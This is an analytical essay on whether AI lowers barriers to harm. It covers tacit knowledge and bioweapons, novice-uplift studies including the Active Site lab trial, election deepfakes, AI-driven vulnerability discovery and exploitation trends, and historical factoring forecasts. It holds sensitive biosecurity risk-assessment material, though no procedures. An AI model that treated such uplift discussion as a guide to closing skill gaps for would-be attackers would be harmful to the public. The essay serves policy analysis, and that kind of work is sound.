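In 1995, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing a nuclear weapon depends on judgement that designers gain by practice and pass on in person. If a generation stopped designing bombs, that judgement could die with the last designers even if all the documents survived, and nuclear weapons could in that sense be "uninvented".

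Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, made a similar case about biology in the book *Barriers to Bioweapons*, and she extends it to AI in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main evidence comes from the Soviet Union, where one institute designed weapons and other facilities produced them. One plant took five years to make its weapon, despite receiving detailed instructions and samples. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the designers came to work with them. Adapting the process to local equipment and conditions then took three more years of testing.

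The people at that plant were professionals with state support. If they could not work only from documents, a novice working alone should do much worse.

Researchers distinguish three kinds of tacit knowledge, which Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, describe roughly as follows:

- Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down, or has written down, but that is hard to find in practice.
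- Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience.
- Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members coordinate their expertise.

AI can most easily help with weak tacit knowledge, because a model can find or reconstruct what experts seldom write down. Somatic knowledge is harder to convey because it includes a feel for delicate procedures that a text cannot provide. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that lab workers learn it from mentors at the bench. A single person cannot hold communal knowledge, which tends to disappear when a team splits up, according to Ouagrham-Gormley.

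She adds two arguments that apply even if AI gives good advice. First, novices cannot tell good advice from bad, so they will follow a wrong instruction as readily as a right one. Second, turning a harmful organism into a weapon takes several more stages, each with its own skills, and failure at any stage can ruin the project. Secrecy makes all this harder, because people hiding from the police cannot organise their work in ways that help them learn.

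If she is right, AI increases the supply of instructions, which were already plentiful, while skill remains the scarcest input.

The Soviet history is good evidence that documents were not enough to produce a military weapon in a factory, but someone who wants to cause harm may need much less than that. Judging the risk by what a military weapon requires is a mistake similar to the one analysts made about deepfakes when they took the best videos as the standard.

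### Quickly learned skills and expert judgement

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio argued that the term "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty, and estimated how long a beginner would need to learn each one.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
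| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier, but they object to people using the difficulty of the last row to argue that novices could not manage the first three. They also claim that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic laboratory skills, in which case the difficulty of the hardest skills in the table would not protect anyone.

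American universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022, and some 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in biological engineering. These figures are cited as evidence that basic skills are common. They show that many people can learn laboratory work, but nearly all of those people had teachers. A lone attacker would not, so the "weeks without" supervision figure in the first row matters more. That figure is an estimate by experienced scientists.

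In a more radical objection, Brent and McKelvey break tacit knowledge down into separate abilities and argue that an AI model can put guidance on each into words. They also discuss a Norwegian terrorist with no scientific training who taught himself difficult chemistry from online sources. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes manage without a mentor, but not how often, because failed attempts are rarely studied. It is also limited as evidence about biology, because chemistry does not require keeping organisms alive.

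Ouagrham-Gormley's article contains a reply to both objections, although it does not mention SecureBio. She accepts that scientists can make some tacit knowledge explicit when they work side by side, but says that analysts are wrong to define all tacit knowledge this way. Some personal knowledge is unconscious, so the person who has it cannot describe it to a model or anyone else. She also insists that instructions always need adapting to the place where people use them.

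Her second point partly agrees with SecureBio's table, which puts adaptation among the skills that take months to years. The two sides mainly disagree about whether an attacker would need such skills. Ouagrham-Gormley is considering a complete weapons programme, while Jia and colleagues are considering the least an attacker could do to cause serious harm. This disagreement is hard to settle in public because a convincing demonstration that the easy route works would be dangerous. But researchers can test how quickly novices learn harmless versions of the work and whether AI helps them.

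### Tests on a screen

The cheapest tests use written questions, and by 2025 AI models did very well on them. On one test of practical virology problems, the best model scored 43.8 percent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialties scored 22.1 percent, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

A model may score highly on a test even if a novice could not get the same answers out of it. To measure how much models help novices, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices questions and computer-based tasks from eight sets of biology problems. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use several leading models from 2025. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

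With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or about three and a half times. The study's figure of 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87) is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Novices with AI still got more than four in five answers wrong, but experts also found these questions hard.

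Novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7 percent, novices without it 5.1 percent and experts 22.2 percent. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

The sample was also small and unusual. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks. Some participants already had experience testing or prompting AI models, which most novices lack. Even so, the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so people were not making full use of them.

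AI gave novices no advantage on one set of problems, where they scored 53 percent with it and 58 percent without it. Zhang and colleagues think this was because everyone in this part received the key scientific paper, which left less for AI to find. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for these problems. If they are right about the paper, much of AI's benefit elsewhere came from finding information, which Ouagrham-Gormley considers the least important part of the work.

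#### Can a written test measure tacit knowledge?

OpenAI (2025) tried to test tacit knowledge directly before releasing gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. The company first retrained the larger one, as an attacker with technical skill and a large budget might. It then gave this version and several other models multiple-choice questions about threats. Some answers were known only to people in the field, and others only to people who had tried the procedure.

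None of the models reached the experts' consensus score of 80 percent, but they all scored above 63 percent, which was better than about four out of five experts with doctorates did working alone.

Models did worse when they had to write their own answers. For another test, scientists described procedures they had used, altered any they had taken from publications, and wrote three questions about mistakes in each. The 80th-percentile score among 12 experts was 36.4 percent, and every model scored below that. Models may have done so much better on multiple-choice questions partly because the right answer is always on the page.

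Both tests cover only knowledge that people can express in words. If experts can write down the answer to a question, it tests weak tacit knowledge at most, so a perfect score would not prove that a model had replaced somatic or communal knowledge. These results are also old. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026), a level that gpt-oss had not reached.

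Newer tests come closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret experimental data. The tasks use raw data because charts and images chosen for papers may be less ambiguous than what people see in the lab. But the model is still given data from an experiment that somebody else has done.

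### The Active Site trial

Few studies have put novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot in which people with no laboratory experience tried a common but complex task, either with AI and the internet or with the internet alone. Pilots like this had at most ten participants, too few to detect any effect that wasn't very large.

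The largest trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people for Active Site, a research nonprofit, and described the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). None of the recruits had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, so many knew some theory.

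The team randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks, a total of 156 hours.

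Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, choose what they needed from a list that included irrelevant items, and do the work without help from staff. They could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. Participants started with a warm-up, followed by three core tasks. Task A tested careful handling over several days. Task B began with planning that participants could do on a computer and ended with work by hand. Task C was to make the final product, and participants could try it only after succeeding at Task A. The remaining task, measurement, was not part of the core.

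| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 78% | 82% |
| Core task A | 55% | 69% |
| Core task B | 18% | 16% |
| Core task C | 12% | 18% |
| Measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The team had decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Five people did so with the internet alone and four with AI. AI users did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

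The difference on task A came closest to statistical significance, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. It was significant among people who attended at least 90 percent of the sessions, at 80 percent against 63 percent. AI users also succeeded at task A about six days earlier on average. These results deserve some weight, but the team made many comparisons, and a few can look significant by chance.

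Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into smaller steps. At 21 of the 22 steps, a larger share of the AI group had succeeded. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear in every comparison and nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones. A small lead at the start of a task can therefore persist through the later steps.

People in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a technique should look. Between weeks two and eight, the AI users' opinion of their tool fell, while people without AI grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

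### What nine completions can show

The P value for the main result was 0.759, which means that if AI made no difference, the AI group would still do at least this well compared with the other group about 76 percent of the time. The result is therefore not evidence that AI helped, that it was useless, or that it did harm. If two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have been ahead, at 7.8 percent against 6.6 percent.

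Nine completions are too few to estimate AI's effect precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The team planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of people would finish with the internet alone and 40.4 percent with AI, while outside forecasters expected 12 and 27 percent. Far fewer finished, so the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 450 people in each group, six times as many as this one had, for a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling.

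Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices could do a task with the internet alone, the estimate implies that about 28 could do it with AI, and the interval runs from about 15 to 52.

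The statistical model's estimate of the probability that AI helps at all was 85.5 percent. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. It is still good evidence that mid-2025 AI models did not make the average novice five or ten times as likely to succeed at such tasks.

The average novice may not be the right person to study, however, because some participants were evidently much better than others at the work in general. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains the low completion rate by noting that the chances of success at the three tasks multiply. But 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded at both B and C, when only about 2 percent (0.18 × 0.12) would have if success at the two tasks had been unrelated. A threat model should therefore estimate how many of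 the people who want to cause harm have this general ability, and how much AI would help them.

The trial also provides evidence on the older argument over tacit knowledge, regardless of what AI contributes. More than half of the internet group succeeded at task A, which experts had expected to be hard because people usually learn such work from a mentor. This supports Jia and colleagues' claim that novices can learn basic techniques within weeks, even without supervision. But far fewer people succeeded at tasks B and C, which is evidence that novices find the whole sequence very hard.

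Some features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain anything or hide. The tasks were separate exercises, and some were simplified. The team lowered the pass mark for task C after the study, but before it knew who had been in which group. No task involved turning a product into a weapon.

Other features made success harder. Participants had only eight weeks and could not study between sessions or ask anyone for help. They were also students with a paid summer job, while a real attacker might be far more determined. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote for the evaluation organisation METR (2026) that the trial may have underestimated what AI can do because many people were slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40 percent of AI users never showed the models a picture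 of their work. But how much participants used AI did not predict success at task A, so more use alone might not have helped.

### Failures of advice and failures of hands

Task B was the only task on which the AI group succeeded less often than the internet group. This is odd, because the first part of the task was pure planning and should have suited a language model. In November 2026 a team from SecureBio and RAND went back to the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks to find out why. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what they found.

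In the original records, 60 of the 77 AI users requested materials for task B, and 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded. It looked as if AI had helped nearly everyone start the laboratory work with a good plan, and the other 44 had then failed because they lacked practical skill. On this reading, the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 56, or 21 percent.

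But in the records, a request counted as correct if the right materials were anywhere in it. Many people had asked for several options, perhaps because they didn't know which was right. The notebooks showed what they had used in their last attempt. Twenty-seven people had used the wrong materials, including the four already counted as wrong in the original records. Another four had the right materials but the wrong method. That left 29 people with a plan that could have worked.

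| AI users who requested materials for task B | Original records | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Had the wrong plan | 4 | 31 |
| Had the right plan but failed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those with the right plan | 21% | 41% |

The recount did not change the number of successes, but it reduced the number of failures attributed to practical difficulties from 44 of 48 to 17. In the other 31 failures, the plan was already wrong, so the novices could not have succeeded however skilled they were in the laboratory.

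Hong and colleagues had already reported that the models often gave wrong answers in the planning part of this task, but they did not have an accurate count of how many people had carried those errors into the laboratory. Without that count, readers could take the trial as confirming that a lack of tacit knowledge was the obstacle.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans acknowledge that 41 percent is an upper estimate, writing that the rate "could be as high as" that. The 31 people with bad plans might have failed at the laboratory work even with good ones. Those who found the right plan may have been more careful or knowledgeable than the rest, and so better in the laboratory. Even in this group, 17 of 29 people failed, so the recount does not show that practical skill is unimportant.

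If better advice had given all 60 people the right plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed task B instead of 12. That would be 32 percent of the AI group, compared with 18 percent of the internet group. If the people who had bad plans were only half as successful at the lab work as the others, the total would be about 18, or 24 percent. Either figure would have put the AI group ahead on this task, although most people would still have failed at task C.

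A plan can be wrong because the model made a mistake, or because the user asked a vague question, left out something important or ignored a good answer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that the models of mid-2025 made serious mistakes and coped badly with poorly written questions. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and depend less on how well the user writes, so the team thinks future trials could show a larger benefit.

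This prediction is reasonable because it concerns a specific point at which many people failed. It also weakens one of Ouagrham-Gormley's arguments. Novices cannot recognise bad advice, as she says, and the recount suggests that many of them followed it. But this protects the public only while models give bad advice, and models are improving quickly. Her argument about skills that no text can teach does not depend on the models' accuracy.

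The prediction still needs a laboratory test. The evidence that newer models give better advice comes from their answers, and the 2025 results had already shown that good answers may not lead to finished work. SecureBio also has a position in this debate. Mak is an author of both the reanalysis and the October article on tacit knowledge, and several SecureBio researchers worked on the computer-based study of novices. Although these ties don't cast doubt on the counts, they are a reason for another group to repeat the trial.

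### Evidence on newer models and automated laboratories

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* seems at first to contradict the Active Site trial. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks.

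Neither result conflicts with Active Site's. Earlier studies had already found that AI helps a lot with work like writing a plan. And novices who succeed with AI may have succeeded without it. In the Active Site trial, 69 percent of AI users succeeded at task A, but so did 55 percent of those working without AI.

A trial with current models would be much more informative, but in November 2026 Rodriguez, Mak and Admans still described such trials as yet to come. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, and Righetti saw four new leading models appear while it was running. In the METR post, he proposes running similar trials about twice a year and says that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Until someone runs such trials, the best laboratory evidence will be about models well over a year old.

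Researchers also need to study people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university-level biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A trial that included only novices would not detect this. Righetti expects studies of expert teams to be much harder, since experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

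Novices could also get around their lack of skill by having machines do the work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the instruments. The person making the request does not need the practical knowledge to do the experiment themselves.

That knowledge is still needed, but other people supply it. Scientists built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, interpreted some of the results and stepped in when equipment failed. The demonstrations covered a narrow range of work, and Turner points out that they do not show that novices could do anything dangerous there. But if such laboratories start to accept work from strangers, a trial of novices' manual skill will no longer show what they can get done.

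## Why harm does not always follow when a bottleneck disappears

Several of the bottlenecks described so far have eased or disappeared, but the expected harms have not always followed. The strongest argument against alarm is that a lack of the resource may never have held attackers back. In that case, the claim that attackers need it would be false, and making it easier to get would change little.

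This objection also undermines the original reassurance. If a crude edit would have worked just as well as a deepfake, the difficulty of making deepfakes wasn't protecting elections. Political deepfakes and software flaws are good tests of the objection because people have counted actual cases of both.

### What people predicted for 2020 and 2024

Deepfakes played only a small part in the 2020 US election, although many commentators had feared they would spread political misinformation on a large scale. The fears returned before the 2024 presidential race. According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), that race was supposed to be the "first AI election", and experts warned of a flood of deepfakes and fabricated evidence of fraud. The Associated Press wrote in an analysis quoted in CJR's *Mindless Reply* (2024) that AI could transform American elections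 "and perhaps threaten democracy itself".

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan checked such fears against the evidence. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world. In 39 of them, nobody intended to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Another four cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 attempts at political deception.

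The database probably missed many cases, especially in private messages. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund had 133 entries, though it started in September 2023. But even ten times as many deceptive fakes would have been few for a year of elections worldwide. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) used a different database and also found that only a fraction of political deepfakes online were deceptive, even during elections.

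### Why crude edits were enough

For each deceptive case, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what similar content would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring a photo editor or a voice actor. None of the estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which collected falsehoods about the 2024 US election, found seven times as many "cheap fakes", made without AI, as AI-generated ones.

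The cost estimates show that people did not need AI to make the fakes they made. They are weaker evidence about fakes that nobody has tried yet, such as a different video for each of 10,000 voters. At a few hundred dollars per video, making those without AI would cost millions.

Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that audiences limit propaganda more than production does. People mostly accept falsehoods that fit what they already believe, with or without a polished video. Extra material competes for the attention of the same partisans, while opponents remain hard to persuade. Schneier agrees in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election* and adds that people share such material as social signalling. In the scarcest-input model, attention runs out first, so making propaganda easier to produce has little effect.

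Propagandists may not need falsehoods. The essay *AI safety is not a model property* cites research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

Kapoor and Narayanan think their explanation fits best where the country is polarised, the race is close and the main parties are equally able to reach voters. It may not hold where one side has been short of material.

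### The 2026 midterms

By mid-October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project had found more than 220 US midterm ads with AI-generated material. Most included no disclosure of this to viewers, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80 percent of the AI-generated ads. Some showed opponents alongside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton.

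If the $137 million and the 220 ads refer to roughly the same material, the average ad cost more than $600,000. AI footage is cheap, so most of that money probably paid for airtime. This supports the view that distribution is the expensive part of propaganda, but that expense doesn't stop a campaign that has already budgeted for it.

The 220 ads are not directly comparable with the 78 cases from 2024, because WIRED counted many kinds of AI use in many countries. These reports also came out before the vote. In late October, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that the electoral effect was "yet to be seen". The midterm evidence therefore shows that campaigns have adopted AI, but not that it changed any votes.

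### Twice as many software flaws

Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 new software flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The figure comes from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. But Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck also says the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent.

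A stable share sounds reassuring, but it does not mean a stable number. Cornelißen gives totals of 48,150 flaws for 2025 and 100,222 for 2026 so far. If attackers exploited 1.4 percent in both years, the numbers would be

48,150 × 0.014 = 674 and 100,222 × 0.014 = 1,403.

If the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number exploited also doubles. The share would have had to fall to about 0.67 percent to keep that number at 674.

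The share fell between the two years, though not by that much. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (Garrity, 2026) puts it at 1.9 percent in the first half of 2025 and 1.4 percent in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *2026 State of Exploitation* (2026) counted 884 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. Cornelißen's figure for 2026, with six weeks of the year left, is 1,363, which is 54 percent more.

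Other comparisons show the same pattern. Garrity's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* gives half-yearly growth. *Don't swing at everything* (2026), from Talos, the security research unit of the network company Cisco, compares mid-2026 with a year earlier. Hinton's *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (2026) reports newer Talos figures.

| Source | Comparison | Published flaws | Flaws newly listed as exploited |
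|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity | First half of 2026 with the previous six months | +45% | +10% |
| Cisco Talos | Mid-2026 with a year earlier | +49% | +13% |
| Hinton | October 2026 with a year earlier | +105% | +37% |

The number of exploited flaws is a better guide to danger than the share of registered flaws that are exploited, because record-keeping affects how many are registered. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, does not calculate that share because more organisations can now register flaws. Some of the 2026 increase in registered flaws also comes from old records that organisations have only now added, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*.

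The share of flaws that are exploited also depends on which flaws are counted. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized* reports 422 exploited flaws for 2025, less than half of 884, because it covers only flaws published that year. Comparing its 1 percent with the 1.4 percent for 2026 would suggest an increase, whereas Garrity's consistent series shows a fall. Even the number of exploited flaws is a rough measure of harm, since attackers may use one flaw against ten computers and another against a million.

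#### Why exploitation grew more slowly than discovery

Many attackers already had enough known flaws to exploit. Organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the known exploited flaws detected in their systems, according to Verizon figures reported in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026). A criminal who can get in through an old flaw gains little from a new one, much as a propagandist who can mislead viewers with a jump cut gains little from a deepfake. The NCSC's finding that recent AI-assisted attacks used no novel weaknesses fits this explanation.

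Attackers also seem no more drawn to flaws found with AI than to other flaws. Garrity traced 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent. But researchers had reported most of the 1,061 to get them fixed, and the list would not include flaws that attackers found and kept secret.

Secret discoveries should show up as flaws that attackers exploit on or before the day of publication. In Garrity's data, such flaws made up 29 percent of those exploited in 2025 (roughly 256) and 23 percent in the first half of 2026 (roughly 116), so there was no sign of a surge by June.

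### What else holds attackers back

If the named resource was not the main obstacle, something else was, and that could also disappear.

The most basic limit is motive, because most people who could do serious harm don't want to. Motive isn't a resource, and a tool that makes harm easier doesn't make anyone want to cause it, though it does let people act on weaker motives. A war or a bitter election can also give many people a motive at once, and no test of an AI model would predict that.

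Distribution is a true bottleneck, at least for propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan call it the key one for influence operations because generative AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but not to spread. This bottleneck could weaken if AI systems learn to run convincing social media accounts. *AI safety is not a model property* recommends testing for one such ability, holding a persuasive political conversation over a long period. Other harms, such as sexual deepfakes of private people, need hardly any distribution.

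Criminals also have to turn access to a company's network into money, so a gang that can negotiate with only ten victims a month has little use for a thousand break-ins. AI could take over much of the negotiating, but it could do less about banks that block suspicious transfers. Criminals may still find other ways to collect. The need to collect money doesn't limit attackers who want disruption instead.

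Fear of being caught and punished may explain why nobody repeated a famous election deepfake. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters got calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Another possible explanation is that few voters would believe that the president was phoning them.

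Deterrence depends on the police being able to identify and reach attackers. It works poorly against attackers in countries that protect them, and it weakens as attackers move from online services to open-weight models.

Defenders can use the same tools as attackers. Help Net Security reports that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used AI to find and fix 271 flaws for a single release. Other projects have struggled to keep up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examines Anthropic's public list of flaws that its models have found. By November 2 the list had 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed.

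That figure may understate the repairs, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic. Still, somebody has to check each report, and many are wrong. The maintainers of curl rejected 19 of 34 reports from one Anthropic scanner and had yet to assess nine. Defenders therefore have their own bottleneck, which is the labour of checking reports and repairing flaws. If AI removes it, they will benefit much more from easier discovery of flaws. Until then, an attacker with a similar model might also find any flaw that remains unfixed.

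### How much a quiet record proves

If a harm is expected to be frequent, a few years with little of it are evidence against that expectation. Researchers found only dozens of deceptive election fakes in 2024, which was reason enough for anyone who had expected thousands to change their mind.

Three years without a catastrophe prove very little about rare and severe harms. Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is either 1 percent, because the lost bottleneck never mattered, or 10 percent, because it did. The chance of three quiet years is 0.99³, or 97 percent, in the first case and 0.9³, or 73 percent, in the second. After three quiet years, someone who initially thought the two cases equally likely should still put the probability of the higher risk at 43 percent. Even an event with a 63 percent chance of happening each year has about a 1 in 20 chance of not happening for three years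 in a row.

The deepfake record is therefore good evidence about routine propaganda but poor evidence about a single convincing fake that an attacker might save for a military crisis or the eve of a close vote.

We can also infer little about biological weapons from this record. AI saved political forgers a few hundred dollars because cheap substitutes, such as the jump cut, already existed. If laboratory skill is as scarce as Ouagrham-Gormley believes, a novice who wants a weapon has no such substitute, so removing that bottleneck could matter far more.

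Most election forecasts were about voters who believe a fake, but fakes can also do harm that a count of deceptive videos would miss. Schiff, a co-author of the researcher Kaylyn Schiff, told PolitiFact that deepfakes seemed quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility. Politicians can also dismiss genuine recordings as AI-generated, a problem known as the liar's dividend. Before the midterms, experts worried that voters would start to doubt what was real (Walker, 2026, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*).

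When a predicted harm does not appear, the forecaster can always say that it must be somewhere else. This reply can become an excuse, so it deserves weight only when the forecaster names the harm and a way to measure it.

### Irrelevant or late?

If a year passes without harm after a bottleneck disappears, the bottleneck may never have mattered, or the harm may still be coming. These explanations predict different behaviour from attackers.

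If the bottleneck was irrelevant, groups that always had plenty of the resource should have done little extra harm with it, and other attackers should keep using crude methods even when better ones are freely available. If the harm is only delayed, attempts should rise before successes do, probably starting with the most capable groups. Harm could also jump when some other scarce input becomes easy to get.

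A rise in the total number of deceptive election fakes, or in the number of people who believe them, would be better evidence of delayed harm than a rise in the share made with AI. That share could grow just because forgers are replacing their old editing software. Researchers could also test whether the polish AI adds makes a falsehood more persuasive by showing people crude and polished versions of it.

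For software, Garrity found that attackers had exploited about 200 flaws from the first half of 2026 within 31 days of publication, close to the figures of 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. This favours the explanation that the bottleneck was irrelevant, but Garrity warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so it is too early to tell.

Newer figures suggest that harm may come late. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of security flaws that it has confirmed attackers are using. It added an average of 24 flaws a month from January to June 2026 and 35 a month from July to November, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV additions by month*. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions by November 27, 45 percent more than its 2025 figure of 224.

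The rise appears steeper in VulnCheck's numbers. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or about 83 a month. Cornelißen's total of 1,363 by mid-November would leave 868 for the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. This comparison holds only if both figures use the same definition, and Cornelißen's article does not make clear whether they do.

Neither list shows why the numbers rose. Attackers may be using AI to write exploits, or they may have more published flaws to choose from. An analyst could check whether the increase is mostly in flaws that used to take an expert weeks to exploit. If it is, the shortage of experts had been protecting people. If the increase is mostly in easy flaws, cheaper labour is a more likely explanation than the end of that shortage.

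## How quickly resource arguments expire

Cryptographers have been estimating when bottleneck arguments will expire for about half a century. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An eavesdropper with enough computing power could usually work out the key, so the message is safe only while that much power is out of reach. Cryptographers can state how much of the scarce resource an attack needs far more exactly than analysts of deepfakes or biological weapons can, and several of their old estimates have since been tested.

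### A message that would "never be recovered"

In August 1977 a column in *Scientific American* described RSA, an encryption method named after its inventors, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. The column included a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now called RSA-129. Anyone who could split that number into its two prime factors could read the message. The inventors offered $100 to the first person to do so, but were confident that "the message will never be recovered". Rivest estimated that factoring even a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years with the best known method, on an imaginary machine that did a billion multiplications a second.

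It took 17 years to factor RSA-129, a 129-digit number published in 1977 as a challenge to break RSA encryption. *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage* (Atkins, Graff and colleagues) describes how about 600 volunteers lent the project idle time on more than 1,600 machines. After less than 220 days of this work and 45 hours on a parallel computer, the team found the factors on April 2, 1994. They used them to decrypt the challenge's secret message, which gave the paper its title.

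Atkins and colleagues suspect that part of Rivest's error came from miscounting zeros, and that the right figure for the method he had in mind was 4 quadrillion years. Better mathematics accounts for almost all the rest. Atkins and colleagues calculate that a newer method would probably factor RSA-129 in two months on Rivest's imaginary machine, which engineers still could not easily build in 1994. That is 240 quadrillion times faster than Rivest's estimate.

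Faster computers could not have closed such a gap. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it grows about 2,600-fold in 17 years and would take 87 years to grow 240 quadrillion-fold.

Other forecasts of the time had the same weakness. The mathematician Richard Guy wrote in 1976 that he would be surprised if anyone regularly factored 80-digit numbers that century. According to *Factoring method chronology*, a list of advances in the field, researchers had factored a hard 69-digit number by 1983 and a hard 100-digit number by 1991, each time with a new method.

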